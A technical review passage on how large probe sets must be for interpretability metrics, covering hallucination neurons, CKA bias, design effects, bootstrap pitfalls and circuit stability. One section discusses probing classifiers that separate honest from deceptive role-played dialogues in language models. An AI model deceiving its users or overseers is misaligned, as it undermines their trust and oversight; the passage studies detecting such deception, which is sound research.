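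Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also measured reliability, which is how much of the variation in scores between weights is real. If $V_{\text{total}}$ is the variance of the scores across weights and $V_{\text{slice}}$ is the part that comes from which slice of text they used, then

$$\text{reliability}=\frac{V_{\text{total}}-V_{\text{slice}}}{V_{\text{total}}}.$$

A reliability of 100% would mean that every weight gets the same score on any slice of text, and 0% would mean that all the differences in scores come from the text. Reliability was around 85–90% for the sparse models and 47% for Pythia.

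Reliability can be low because the true scores vary little, even if the measurements are no noisier. Suppose the slices add noise with a variance of 0.01 in each of two models. If the weights' true scores have a variance of 0.08 in one model and 0.01 in the other, the reliabilities are 89% and 50%. Something like this seems to have happened. According to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, the gap between sparse and dense models widened mostly because more of the dense weights had scores near 0.5, where a lucky slice can make a poor rule look good.

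The ranking of the four models held with other thresholds and other rule-writing models, but the percentages changed, by up to about 30 percentage points when a different language model wrote the rules. The ten slices also came from the same kind of text as the first, so high reliability does not show whether a rule would work on other kinds of text.

The main cause was the small size of the probe set, since a single slice had too little text to judge a weight. The figures that collapsed when re-measured were the study's own preliminary ones, so no earlier claim about dense models failed to replicate.

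### Hallucination neurons

In late 2025, *H-Neurons* reported that a model's hallucinations (false or unsupported answers) can be detected from a tiny share of its neurons, and that changing those neurons' activity changes that behaviour. The method trains a probing classifier on all the neurons with an L1 penalty, which sets most of the classifier's weights to zero. It treats the neurons with nonzero weights as the hallucination neurons.

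Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated this on two models from a different family, Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. They used probe sets of 2,000 questions from each of TriviaQA (general trivia), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (web searches). The original method labelled individual tokens, while the new one had the model answer each question ten times and kept only the questions it always got right or always got wrong.

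The detection result replicated. The procedure selected between two and nine of 348,160 neurons, depending on the model and questions. On new questions, the classifiers for Gemma had an AUROC of 0.97 on BioASQ, 0.81 on TriviaQA and 0.63 on NQ-Open. Cavus and colleagues say that the first two results exceed the originals, but they compare AUROC with the original paper's accuracy figures, which are on a different scale. Dropping the questions that the model sometimes got right also makes the task easier.

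The evidence that these neurons control hallucination is weaker than the original paper suggested. Setting Gemma's nine TriviaQA neurons to zero lowered its accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, while zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, a difference of only one percentage point. Cavus and colleagues found the first drop larger than the second and statistically significant, but the significance test compared it with the unchanged model, not with the random neurons.

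Turning the neurons off and doubling their activity both made answers less accurate in the two models that Cavus and colleagues tested. If the neurons caused hallucinations, doubling their activity should have lowered accuracy, but turning them off should have raised it. The result looks more like general damage than control over hallucination, and Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't rule out that explanation.

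The claim that held up worst was that hallucination is located in these particular neurons. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 or below −0.7 with at least one unselected neuron, and an L1 penalty chooses almost arbitrarily between such neurons. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation and their classifier weights must add up to 1. The L1 penalty is $|w_1|+|w_2|$, which equals 1 whether the weight is all on the first neuron, all on the second, or split between them. When two neurons are nearly identical, a few training examples can decide which one gets selected.

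An L2 penalty, $w_1^2+w_2^2$, is lowest when the weight is split equally between the neurons. Cavus and colleagues therefore refitted the classifier with an L2 penalty and looked at the neurons with the largest weights. At most 25% of the neurons selected with the L1 penalty were among them, and there was no overlap on NQ-Open.

They also redrew the training data with replacement five times and repeated the selection. To compare two selections $A$ and $B$, they divided the number of neurons in both by the number in either:

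$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

The average overlap between selections, measured as the neurons they share divided by all the neurons in either one, was 0.47 on TriviaQA, 0.69 on BioASQ and 0.45 on NQ-Open. Two selections of eight neurons that share five score 5/11, or 0.45, so about a third of the neurons selected in one TriviaQA run would typically change in the next. There were only five resamples, and each contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, which probably lowers the overlap. The cutoff of 0.7 that Cavus and colleagues use for a stable selection is a rule of thumb.

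The selections weren't random, though. Those for TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, when chance would give practically none, but no neuron appeared in the selections for all three sets of questions. The classifiers carried over better than the neurons. One trained on TriviaQA scored 0.87 on BioASQ and 0.72 on NQ-Open. This suggests that information about hallucination is spread over groups of similar neurons, and that the method picks a few from each group.

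The main problem here is how the neurons are defined, because a small set that predicts hallucination may not be the only one. Correlations between neurons confound the selection, and having few questions makes it less stable. The smaller effect of changing the neurons is harder to explain, because the models, labels and number of neurons all differed from the original study.

### Seventeen honest dialogues

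Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that probing classifiers could separate honest from deceptive responses in Llama-3.3-70B with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. A researcher later reproduced nine of the published scores exactly from the released data, then tried the approach on smaller models. One dataset had 84 honest and 203 deceptive role-playing dialogues, and a single split left about 17 honest ones for validation. The AUROC for a model with 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.88 to 0.97, depending on the random seed used for the split.

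Each of the 17 honest dialogues accounts for 1/17 of the comparisons used to compute the AUROC. If one of them went from being ranked correctly against every deceptive dialogue to being ranked incorrectly against all of them, the score would drop by about 0.06. For a set this small, a standard approximation gives a sampling error of 0.03 to 0.04 for a score around 0.93, so a range of 0.88 to 0.97 is about what to expect.

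This can happen even with a stable classifier. *Cross-validation failure* (2017) repeated a similar experiment with simulated data and the best possible classifier, which didn't learn from the data. The errors were about as large as with a trained classifier.

The researcher switched to five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests on each in turn, so the test covers all 84 honest dialogues. The score was 0.9365, just under the minimum of 0.94 the researcher had set beforehand. With a single split, the model could have passed easily or failed badly depending on the seed.

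In a similar example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), the most accurate of 20 small random test sets contained only one positive case. Repeated five-fold cross-validation with the same share of positives in each fold reduced the standard deviation of the accuracy to 1.2 points. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) also found that repeated splits make scores from small datasets much more stable, and that stability often keeps improving well past the first few splits. But all the splits reuse the same 84 honest dialogues, so their agreement doesn't measure how much the score would change with 84 new ones.

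## How large must a probe set be?

The probe set size needed depends on the metric, because metrics go wrong for different reasons. A single 4,096-token sample was enough in *R-Sparse* to show how concentrated a layer's activity is, but 84 honest dialogues were too few to show whether a probing classifier had passed its test. An average is noisy if it comes from too few independent texts. A count of silent units is too high if the set is too small to activate the units that rarely fire, and uncorrected CKA is too high unless the inputs greatly outnumber the directions in which activations vary.

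The number of examples needed can vary even within one metric. In *The Exceedance Design Effect*, Noonan (2026) studied percentile estimates using 14,041 sentences from 946 documents, each sentence scored by a model that finds names in text. Noonan drew whole documents until they held about 1,000 sentences, estimated the percentile, and repeated this 4,000 times. Estimates of the median were about as precise as if they had come from 217 independent sentences. For the 95th percentile, the equivalent was about 621, because a sentence's document had less influence on whether it scored in the top 5%. Only about 31 of 621 sentences would score above the 95th percentile, so estimates about the top 5% can still be rough. *R-Sparse* also sets its activation thresholds at percentiles, so the amount of text required may depend on the target sparsity.

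### Averages

Suppose a text has $m$ tokens, a unit's activation has variance $\sigma^2$ on each, and any two tokens in the text have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the sum over the text is

$$m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2.$$

Independent tokens would give only the first term. The second comes from the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of tokens, each of which adds a covariance of $\rho\sigma^2$. Averaging over $b$ independent texts, or $n=bm$ tokens, gives

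$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x})=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right],\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

The quantity in brackets is called the design effect in survey research, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective sample size. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the same formula for a language model's repeated answers to one question.

For 50 texts of 200 tokens with $\rho=0.1$, the design effect is $1+199\times0.1=20.9$, so the 10,000 tokens count as about 478 independent ones. Other ways of dividing up 10,000 tokens give very different results:

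| Texts | Tokens per text | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 100.9 | 99 |
| 50 | 200 | 20.9 | 478 |
| 200 | 50 | 5.9 | 1,695 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.9 | 5,263 |

Making the 50 texts longer barely increases the effective size. At 2,000 tokens per text, the total rises tenfold to 100,000, but the effective size rises only to 498. As $m$ grows, $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches but never exceeds $b/\rho$, which is 500 here.

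*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured a ceiling of this kind by having language models rate the same item repeatedly. For the model with the most correlated ratings, ten ratings provided as much information as 1.116 independent ones. Twenty would provide as much as 1.123, and no number of ratings would provide more than 1.130.

The formula assumes that every pair of tokens in a text is equally correlated. In real text, nearby tokens are usually more strongly correlated than distant ones, though Cagnetta and Acevedo found that the correlation levels off above zero as distance grows. The ceiling on the effective size then depends on the level it reaches. If that level is 0.02, very long texts could bring the effective size up to $50/0.02=2{,}500$.

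Unequal text lengths reduce the effective size further. If $m_j$ is the length of text $j$, the size-weighted length $\sum_j m_j^2/\sum_j m_j$ replaces $m$ in the formula, because long texts contribute more pairs. Suppose 49 of the 50 texts have 100 tokens and the last has 5,100. The total is still 10,000 and the mean length is still 200, but the size-weighted length is 2,650 and the effective size drops to 38. Capping the number of tokens taken from any one text prevents this.

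The correlation also differs between units. If a cooking unit is active on every token of every recipe and on nothing else, $\rho$ is 1 and the 10,000 tokens count as only 50 independent tokens. A unit that responds to commas might have a $\rho$ of 0.001, in which case they count as about 8,300.

Researchers can estimate the standard error without knowing $\rho$. If the texts have equal lengths, they average the activation within each text, take the standard deviation of the text means, and divide it by $\sqrt{b}$. In the 50-text example with $\sigma=1$, the text means have a standard deviation of 0.32, so the standard error is 0.046. Treating the tokens as independent would give 0.010. Researchers can also use a small pilot to estimate how many texts a study needs. If a layer's sparsity varies between texts with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, a standard error of 0.2 points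 requires $(2/0.2)^2=100$ texts.

The text means must be computed from the quantity the researcher plans to report. Sparsity in a SiLU or GELU model depends on whether each activation is below a threshold, and that can be correlated within texts even when the activations are not. Noonan found a similar pattern in a question-answering model's scores on 11,873 questions about 1,204 paragraphs. Scores on questions about the same paragraph had a correlation of about zero (−0.003), but whether a score was in the top 10% had a within-paragraph correlation of 0.064.

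### Rare events

If a unit is active on a share $p$ of independent tokens, $n$ tokens will all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $n$ gives

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

If a unit never activates on $n$ independent tokens, its activation rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence (the rule of three). A unit that activates on none of 10,000 tokens could therefore still have an activation rate of one in 3,400.

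Other fields use the rule for the same purpose. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a 1% rate of harmful outputs takes 299 harmless outputs in a row. For drug trials, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives $3/n$ as the upper limit on the risk of a side effect that none of $n$ patients had, and stresses that the drug may still cause it.

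For units whose activations cluster, $n$ should count texts rather than tokens. For example, a unit might activate 20 times in one text in 400 and never in the others. If each text has 500 tokens, the unit's overall rate is one token in 10,000, and applying the rule to tokens gives a probe set of 30,000 tokens. But that is only 60 texts, and 86% of such sets would contain no text that activates the unit. A 95% chance of including at least one requires about 1,200 texts, or 600,000 tokens.

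The rule also covers only one unit at a time. A layer with 4,000 units that each activate on one token in 10,000 would still have about 200 silent units after 30,000 independent tokens. To have at least a 95% chance of catching all of them,

$$n\approx\frac{\ln(4{,}000/0.05)}{p}=\frac{11.3}{p},$$

or about 113,000 tokens.

Seeing no events is weak evidence for choosing between two low rates. By Kaur's formula, it takes 458 harmless outputs in a row to favour a harmful-output rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by ten to one. If a unit activates on either one token in 10,000 or one in 20,000, it takes about 46,000 tokens without an activation to favour the lower rate by the same ratio.

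The probe set itself can show whether the share of never-active units has stopped falling. Suppose 200 units activated in exactly one of 50 texts. If the texts are in random order, the last one activates on average $200/50=4$ units that were silent in the other 49. One more text should therefore activate about 4 units that were silent in all 50. If hardly any units activated in only one text, more text of the same kind will change the share very little.

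Activation variance has a similar problem when massive activations dominate it, since its precision depends on how many extreme tokens the probe set contains.

### How many inputs CKA needs

For wide layers of independent random numbers, standard CKA has a floor of $d/(d+n)$, and for real activations the effective dimension $\gamma$ takes the place of $d$. To keep the floor below some value $f$, a researcher needs

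$$n\ge\gamma\,\frac{1-f}{f}.$$

| Effective dimension | Inputs for a floor of 0.05 | Inputs for a floor of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 950 | 4,950 |
| 500 | 9,500 | 49,500 |
| 4,096 | 77,824 | 405,504 |

A few shuffles are enough to estimate $\gamma$. If $n$ inputs give an average shuffled score of $f_0$, then $\gamma$ is about $nf_0/(1-f_0)$. *TextNCA*'s floor of 0.20 at 2,048 tokens corresponds to a $\gamma$ of 512, so reducing its floor to 0.05 would take 9,728 tokens.

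Debiasing is much cheaper. A Gram matrix for 77,824 inputs has about six billion entries and takes up 24 gigabytes at four bytes each. For 1,000 inputs it has one million. The debiased estimator uses the same matrix as the standard one and adds only a few sums. (With a linear kernel, researchers can work from smaller tables whose size depends on the layers' widths, but they still have to run the models on all the text.)

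Debiased CKA still has sampling noise. For two unrelated layers, the score has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2}/n$, or 0.007 with 200 inputs. Lowering standard CKA's floor to 0.007 would take about 7,000 inputs, even with a $\gamma$ of 50. When the layers are related, the noise is larger and shrinks more slowly, roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so researchers have to measure it.

Debiasing adds so little work that it makes sense even for large probe sets. Armenta used it with 25,000 images and layers of 1,024 or 2,048 units. If the units were independent, the floor without debiasing would be 0.04 to 0.08. With debiasing, the shuffled scores were no higher than 0.00054.

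These calculations assume independent inputs. Debiasing leaves out each row's similarity to itself, but not its similarity to other tokens from the same text. In the extreme case, where every token in a text has the same vector, the floor returns to about $\gamma/(\gamma+b)$, where $b$ is the number of texts. With 50 texts and a $\gamma$ of 50, the floor is about 0.5, no matter how many tokens the texts contain. Using one row per text avoids the problem.

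CKA can also be too low for a reason that extra inputs won't fix. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, compared one vision model, DINOv2-g, with 16 language models. The vision model processed images or video clips, and the language models read captions of them. Each caption mentions some parts of a scene and omits others, which makes the language model's vector a noisy measurement of the scene. The observed CKA is

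$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{observed}}=\mathrm{CKA}^{*}\times A_x\times A_y,$$

where $\mathrm{CKA}^{*}$ compares the average vectors for each scene and the factors $A_x$ and $A_y$, between 0 and 1, measure how reliable each side is. If the images are perfectly reliable and single captions have a factor of 0.5, a true score of 0.6 will come out as 0.3 with a thousand scenes or a million.

Averaging several captions per scene helps. If the noise has the same shape as the differences between scenes, averaging five captions raises the factor from 0.5 to 0.83 and the score to 0.5. Kutlu proves that averaging helps even more when the shapes differ. On 5,000 video clips, predictions from two captions per clip matched the CKA measured with 6, 12 and 18 captions to within 0.004 on average.

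The correction can change which model looks best. With single captions, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters had a higher CKA than any of the 7-billion-parameter language models. After correction, it scored lower than the Pythia models on the video clips.

### Resampling whole texts

Many metrics have no simple formula for their standard error, so researchers estimate it with a bootstrap. The tokens in a text depend on each other, so the bootstrap has to resample whole texts. With 50 texts, the researcher draws 50 at random with replacement, includes all of a text's tokens each time it is drawn, and recomputes the metric. The standard deviation of the metric over about a thousand repetitions estimates its standard error.

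Noonan compared resampling whole questions with resampling single rows, using 25,028 scores for partly finished solutions to 500 questions. The goal was to estimate a cutoff that about 89% of the scores fall below. With single rows, the share below the estimated cutoff was between 88.8% and 89.4% in the middle 90% of repetitions. With whole questions, the range was 87.6% to 90.5%, and the standard deviation was 4.5 times as large.

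That comparison used scores with small random amounts added to break ties. With the original scores, which took only nine values and were zero in 67% of cases, resampling whole questions made the standard deviation just 9% larger. ReLU activations also contain many exact zeros, so the effect of resampling by text could be very different for a threshold near zero than for one well above it. It is therefore worth running the bootstrap on the exact statistic the paper reports.

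A bootstrap is unreliable when there are few texts, and it can only measure variation within the population the texts came from. In a study Noonan describes, a cutoff set on 1,000 examples to cover 95% of new ones covered only 90.6% of another 500. Pooling all 1,500 scores and splitting them at random 200 times gave an average coverage of 95.0%. Random splits mix the two groups, so they hide any difference between them.

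### Why an ordinary bootstrap spoils debiased CKA

Debiased CKA reduces bias by leaving out the diagonal of each Gram matrix, which holds each input's dot product with itself. Suppose a probe set contains the inputs A, B, C and D, and a bootstrap draws A, A, C and D. The entry in row 1, column 2 is now also A's dot product with itself, but the estimator keeps it because it lies off the diagonal.

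A bootstrap resample of $n$ inputs has $n(n-1)$ off-diagonal positions, and the two inputs at any position are the same with probability $1/n$. The bootstrap therefore adds back an average of $n-1$ terms that compare an input with itself, nearly as many as the $n$ that debiasing removed.

The resampled scores therefore centre near standard CKA. They would be close to 0.976 instead of 0.001 for Tang and colleagues' random numbers, and near 0.72 instead of 0.65 for their unrelated language models. A 95% interval made from these scores might not contain the original estimate.

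Drawing whole texts doesn't solve this, because a text drawn twice duplicates all of its tokens. The expected number of misplaced self-similarities is then $(b-1)m$, or $n-m$.

Other measures of dependence have a similar problem. *Stable Feature Selection with Applications to MALDI Imaging Mass Spectrometry Data* (2020) describes a rank-based measure that should average zero for unrelated variables in large samples. An ordinary bootstrap creates ties that keep the measure away from zero, but sampling without replacement avoids these ties.

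Sampling without replacement works for debiased CKA too. The researcher draws half the texts at random, computes the score, and repeats this many times. Half-samples are convenient because their spread needs no rescaling. For a statistic that behaves like an average, with variance $V/b$ on $b$ texts, the variance between random half-samples is

$$V\left(\frac{1}{b/2}-\frac{1}{b}\right)=\frac{V}{b},$$

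which is the sampling variance of the full set. Samples of 80% overlap so much that their standard deviation is only half the true standard error, so a researcher who forgets to rescale will report error bars that are too short.

The jackknife leaves out one text at a time. If $\hat\theta_{(j)}$ is the score without text $j$ and $\bar\theta$ is the average of these scores, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{b-1}{b}\sum_{j=1}^{b}\left(\hat\theta_{(j)}-\bar\theta\right)^2}.$$

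With 50 texts, if the leave-one-out scores typically differ from their average by 0.003, the jackknife standard error is 0.021. The method requires recomputing the score only 50 times, and it also shows whether any single text has a large influence on the score.

Kutlu uses a third option, a weighted bootstrap. Each scene keeps its single row and gets a random weight, so its similarity to itself stays on the diagonal, where the estimator can exclude it.

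### What convergence studies found

Researchers sometimes check the size of a probe set by repeating a measurement with more or less data, and in these studies averages stabilize quickly. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) computed a vector for each of 28 languages by averaging activations over 100 to 1,000 sentences. In all six models, the 100-sentence vectors had a median cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the 1,000-sentence vectors. The worst case was one language in Qwen2.5-7B, whose similarity averaged 0.86 over the model's layers.

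The smaller sets were drawn from the same 1,000 sentences, so the curves had to end at exactly 1. If the sentences are independent, the 500-sentence vector differs from the 1,000-sentence vector by about as much as the 1,000-sentence vector differs from its true value. At 900 sentences, the difference is only about a third of that error. The end of such a curve therefore always looks flat, even if the measurement hasn't settled. Comparing two halves with no sentences in common avoids this problem.

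Measuring CKA between image models took more data. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) compared 64 models using 1 to 40 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For most versions of CKA, the scores settled at 10 images per class, or 10,000 in total. A version that responds mainly to each image's closest neighbours needed 30,000 images, and its scores still varied slightly more than the others' across 500 random subsets.

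Similarity scores that stabilized on ImageNet didn't necessarily apply to other datasets. Models trained to classify images were very similar on photographs of pets but much less so on ImageNet. Adding more ImageNet images would only make the estimate of similarity on ImageNet more precise.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models on 800 problems, 200 from each of four domains. The models' activations were more similar on problems that most of them got wrong (CKA of 0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). This difference was stable in random subsets of 100 or 150 problems per domain. With 50 per domain, it stayed in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant for TruthfulQA.

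The evidence for stability is weaker than it sounds. Subsets of 150 out of 200 overlap heavily, and the paper reports a CKA variance below 0.008. If it means variance strictly, the standard deviation could be as high as 0.09, larger than the difference of 0.067.

A stable score can also be biased. Usama and Chang used the standard formula for CKA, without debiasing. If the true score were 0.85 and $\gamma$ were 50, going from 400 inputs to 800 would lower the measured score by only 0.008, which a stability check would easily miss. They found that untrained models were more similar to each other (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), while Tang and colleagues found the reverse with debiased CKA. The two studies used different models and problems, so bias may not explain the disagreement, but recomputing Usama and Chang's scores with the debiased formula would be an easy way to check.

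Extra data can make little difference to a probing classifier's accuracy. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) planted an error in one step of a language model's written reasoning and had the model continue from there. They trained classifiers on the model's activations to predict whether it would ignore, correct or follow the error. Accuracy with 5,000 examples was within 3 percentage points of accuracy with 2,000.

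Changing the labels had a far larger effect. The classifiers were 99.9% accurate with labels from simple keyword rules and 75.0% accurate with labels from another language model. The keyword labels partly reflected which kind of error the researchers had planted, so the classifiers had learned to recognise the kind of error. Adding more examples labelled the same way would not have corrected the misleading result.

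The 2,000 examples also came from the data file in order, and the model ignored the planted error in 67% of them, compared with 45% overall. A random sample of the same size would have avoided this bias.

Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, used a much wider range of sizes. The classifiers had to identify a digit from a maths question using the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, where chance accuracy is 0.10. In Ouro-1.4B, which passes its activations through the same layers several times, accuracy rose from 0.15–0.23 with 77 questions to 0.36 with 5,249. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a standard transformer, it rose only from 0.12–0.14 to 0.19. The larger experiment also tried a less restricted classifier, so the extra questions may not explain the whole gain. Accuracy was still rising in both models at the largest size, and Shalev Merin doesn't know why it rose faster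 in Ouro.

The activations did contain the digit. Shalev Merin made ten copies of each question that differed only in that digit, and subtracted the copies' average activation from each one, which removed everything they had in common. With the same 77 questions, a classifier trained on what remained scored 0.92–0.97 in Ouro and 0.75–0.98 in Qwen. This method requires all ten copies, so it can't read the digit from a single new prompt. But pairing the inputs was a far better way to show that the digit was present than collecting 68 times as many questions.

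### Needed sizes by metric

The table lists the main consideration for each metric. For circuits and other selected sets of units, the probe set size needed also depends on how much overlap a researcher requires between repeated selections.

| Metric | What sets the needed size | How to check it | What more of the same text cannot fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token sparsity and other averages | The number of texts and the correlation within them | Divide the standard deviation of the text means by $\sqrt{b}$ | A different domain, text length or tokenizer |
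| Never-active share | How rare the rarest important units are, counted in texts | Count the units that activated in exactly one text | Units that respond only to other kinds of text |
| Activation variance | The number of extreme tokens | Recompute it without them | Its dependence on text length and the start token |
| Standard CKA | The effective dimension: about $19\gamma$ independent inputs for a floor of 0.05 | Shuffle one layer's rows | Similarity that comes from a few extreme inputs |
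| Debiased CKA | The variation between texts | Use half-samples or a jackknife, by text | Noisy inputs, such as single captions |
| Number of stages | How close the scores are to the threshold | Count again on half-samples | An arbitrary threshold |
| Probing classifier accuracy | The number of distinct questions or texts, in training and in testing | Plot accuracy against training size, and resample the test texts | Misleading labels |
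| Selected units and circuits | The gap between the units that just make the selection and those that just miss it | Select again on two halves with no texts in common | Near-identical units that can replace each other |

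## What should be reported, and how should others repeat it?

Researchers have measured instability more thoroughly for circuits than for sparsity, variance or CKA, so circuits are a good test of which reporting practices matter. A circuit depends on the probe set, because researchers choose its parts by averaging over texts. It also depends on many choices about how to score those parts and how many to keep. Recent experiments have varied both the probe set and these choices.

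### How researchers find a circuit and compare it with another

Researchers look for a circuit by treating a transformer as a graph. The nodes are its MLPs and its attention heads (the units that make up a layer's attention part), and an edge connects each node to every later node that takes its output as input. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if we count a head's three kinds of input separately.

A standard task is indirect object identification, or IOI. The prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". To score an edge, the researcher replaces its value with its value from an altered prompt, such as one with different names. If the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" falls, the edge matters. The researcher averages this effect over many prompts and keeps the edges with the largest averages.

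Testing every edge of GPT-2 small exactly takes about 65,000 runs per prompt. Many studies therefore use edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect from a gradient:

$$S(e)\approx(a'_e-a_e)\cdot\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial a_e}.$$

Here $a_e$ and $a'_e$ are the edge's values on the original and altered prompts, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the output.

Researchers compare two circuits by their Jaccard overlap (the number of edges in both divided by the number in either), as Cavus and colleagues did for sets of neurons. A difference in size lowers the score. If one circuit has 10 edges and the other has 28, the overlap can't exceed 10/28, or 0.36, even if the larger contains the smaller.

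Keeping only the top edges magnifies small errors. Suppose the cutoff is 0.100 and an edge's true average is 0.101, estimated with a standard error of 0.005. That edge will miss the cutoff about 42% of the time, while an edge with an average of 0.200 will practically never miss it. A circuit's edge list can therefore change from one probe set to the next even if its core is stable.

### What happens when the prompts change

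Méloux and colleagues measured how much an edge's effect varies between prompts in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were indirect object identification (IOI), choosing a verb form that agrees with its noun, and completing a year so that it is later than one in the prompt. In GPT-2, the exact effect of an edge had a standard deviation of about half its mean. With the gradient approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

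They then drew 100 bootstrap datasets and ran the circuit search on each, and repeated the search on freshly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. The paraphrases cover only five of the eight combinations of model and task in the results tables, so the published averages aren't quite comparable. The last two columns below use only those five throughout. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the whole model's.

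| Prompts | Published mean overlap | Overlap, same five | Circuit error, same five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Fresh datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Oddly, the bootstrap looks much worse than fresh data. For an average over $n$ prompts with variance $\sigma^2$, the difference between the averages of two fresh datasets has variance $2\sigma^2/n$, and the variance is nearly the same for two bootstrap resamples. A bootstrap resample contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts, but this is how the method simulates sampling error, so it shouldn't add a large penalty. If anything, fresh datasets should agree less, because they can also include new kinds of prompt.

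Something else probably differed between the two experiments, such as the number of prompts. The circuit errors also suggest this. For the base Llama model on IOI, the error was 0.66 with the bootstrap and 0.15 with fresh datasets. The bootstrap repeats some prompts and drops others, which is unlikely to quadruple the error. But this can't be the whole explanation, because on the year task the same model had similar errors (0.21 and 0.24) and very different overlaps (0.42 and 0.74).

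If a paraphrase keeps the original names and numbers, the two sets of prompts share much of their sampling error, which would help explain their high overlap. Méloux and colleagues suggest that circuits are more robust to changes in the prompt distribution than to sampling noise, but fresh datasets contain sampling noise too. The figure of 0.561 is a good reason to distrust a circuit from a single dataset, but it is weak evidence about which causes of instability matter most.

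Méloux and colleagues propose calling a circuit stable if its mean overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Of the eight combinations, only GPT-2 on verb agreement passes, and all its resamples gave the same circuit. They stress that the threshold is tentative and that they tested only gradient-based methods, on three tasks with clear rules.

They also point out that the overlap counts every edge equally, which could hide a core set of edges that recurs across circuits. For the year task in GPT-2, they compared 330 circuits found with many different settings. Only 464 edges appeared in any of them, and seven of those appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. Publishing how often each edge appears would let readers distinguish these seven from the hundreds that appear less often.

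Changing the settings changed the circuit even when the data stayed fixed. On the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama, one reasonable configuration produced a circuit of 10 edges and another produced one of 28. The two circuits shared three edges (an overlap of 0.086), yet their circuit errors were almost identical at 0.20 and 0.19.

### Why error bars over texts miss much of the uncertainty

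In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied the settings much more widely, using GPT-2 small and the IOI task. Mahale combined options, all taken from published implementations, into 15,840 specifications, each a complete set of choices about how to find, score and cut down a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. The statement named the part of the network that dominates (early, middle or late layers) and the circuit's size class.

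Mahale preregistered the study, which means committing to a dated analysis plan before the main runs, and drafted abstracts for both possible outcomes. The main measure was the flip rate, which is how often a randomly chosen pair of specifications disagrees about the statement. If $n_c$ of the $N$ specifications give statement $c$, the flip rate is

$$F=1-\sum_c\frac{n_c}{N}\cdot\frac{n_c-1}{N-1}.$$

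For example, if 100 specifications split 60 to 40 between two statements, the flip rate is 48%.

The measured rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, with 41.1% of the specifications, attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, and the runner-up, with 28.5%, attributed it to late ones. Mahale then computed how often two specifications would still disagree if they had one choice in common:

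| Choice held fixed | Remaining flip rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | 0.5939 | 0.1377 |
| How to remove an edge's contribution | 0.7014 | 0.0302 |
| Size threshold | 0.7070 | 0.0246 |
| Prompt template | 0.7232 | 0.0084 |
| Seed that selects the prompts | 0.7307 | 0.0009 |

Two analysts who agreed on the prompts would therefore disagree almost as often as before. An error bar from resampling texts can't show this, because the researcher computes it with all the other settings fixed. If $s$ stands for the settings and $\hat\theta$ for the estimate, the total variance is

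$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)=\mathbb{E}_s\left[\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta\mid s)\right]+\mathrm{Var}_s\left(\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta\mid s]\right).$$

The first term comes from the texts and shrinks as the probe set grows. The second comes from the settings and doesn't.

The same thing can happen with sparsity. Suppose three defensible thresholds for a SiLU model give sparsities of 60%, 70% and 80%, each with a standard error of 1 point. A researcher who uses the middle threshold will report an interval of about 68% to 72%, which excludes the other two estimates. The choice of texts contributes a variance of 1 and the choice of threshold contributes about 67, so doubling the number of texts would barely change the total variance.

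Prompts could still affect the statements even though fixing them reduced disagreement by only 0.0009. For example, one set of prompts might give "early" with the first metric and "late" with the second, while another set gives the reverse. With many runs of each combination, half of all pairs would disagree whether or not the prompts were fixed. The reduction would be zero, even though changing the prompts with the same metric would flip every statement. Measuring the effect of prompts alone would require changing only the seed. Mahale's statements are also coarse, so many edges could change without changing the statement, which is one reason the result is compatible with the low overlaps that Méloux and colleagues found.

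The headline rate needs similar care. The rule for choosing a circuit's size found no acceptable circuit in 52.3% of specifications. One metric kept 3,947 of its 3,960 specifications, while another kept 877. The surviving circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, so statements that mention size were bound to differ. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate dropped to 27.1%.

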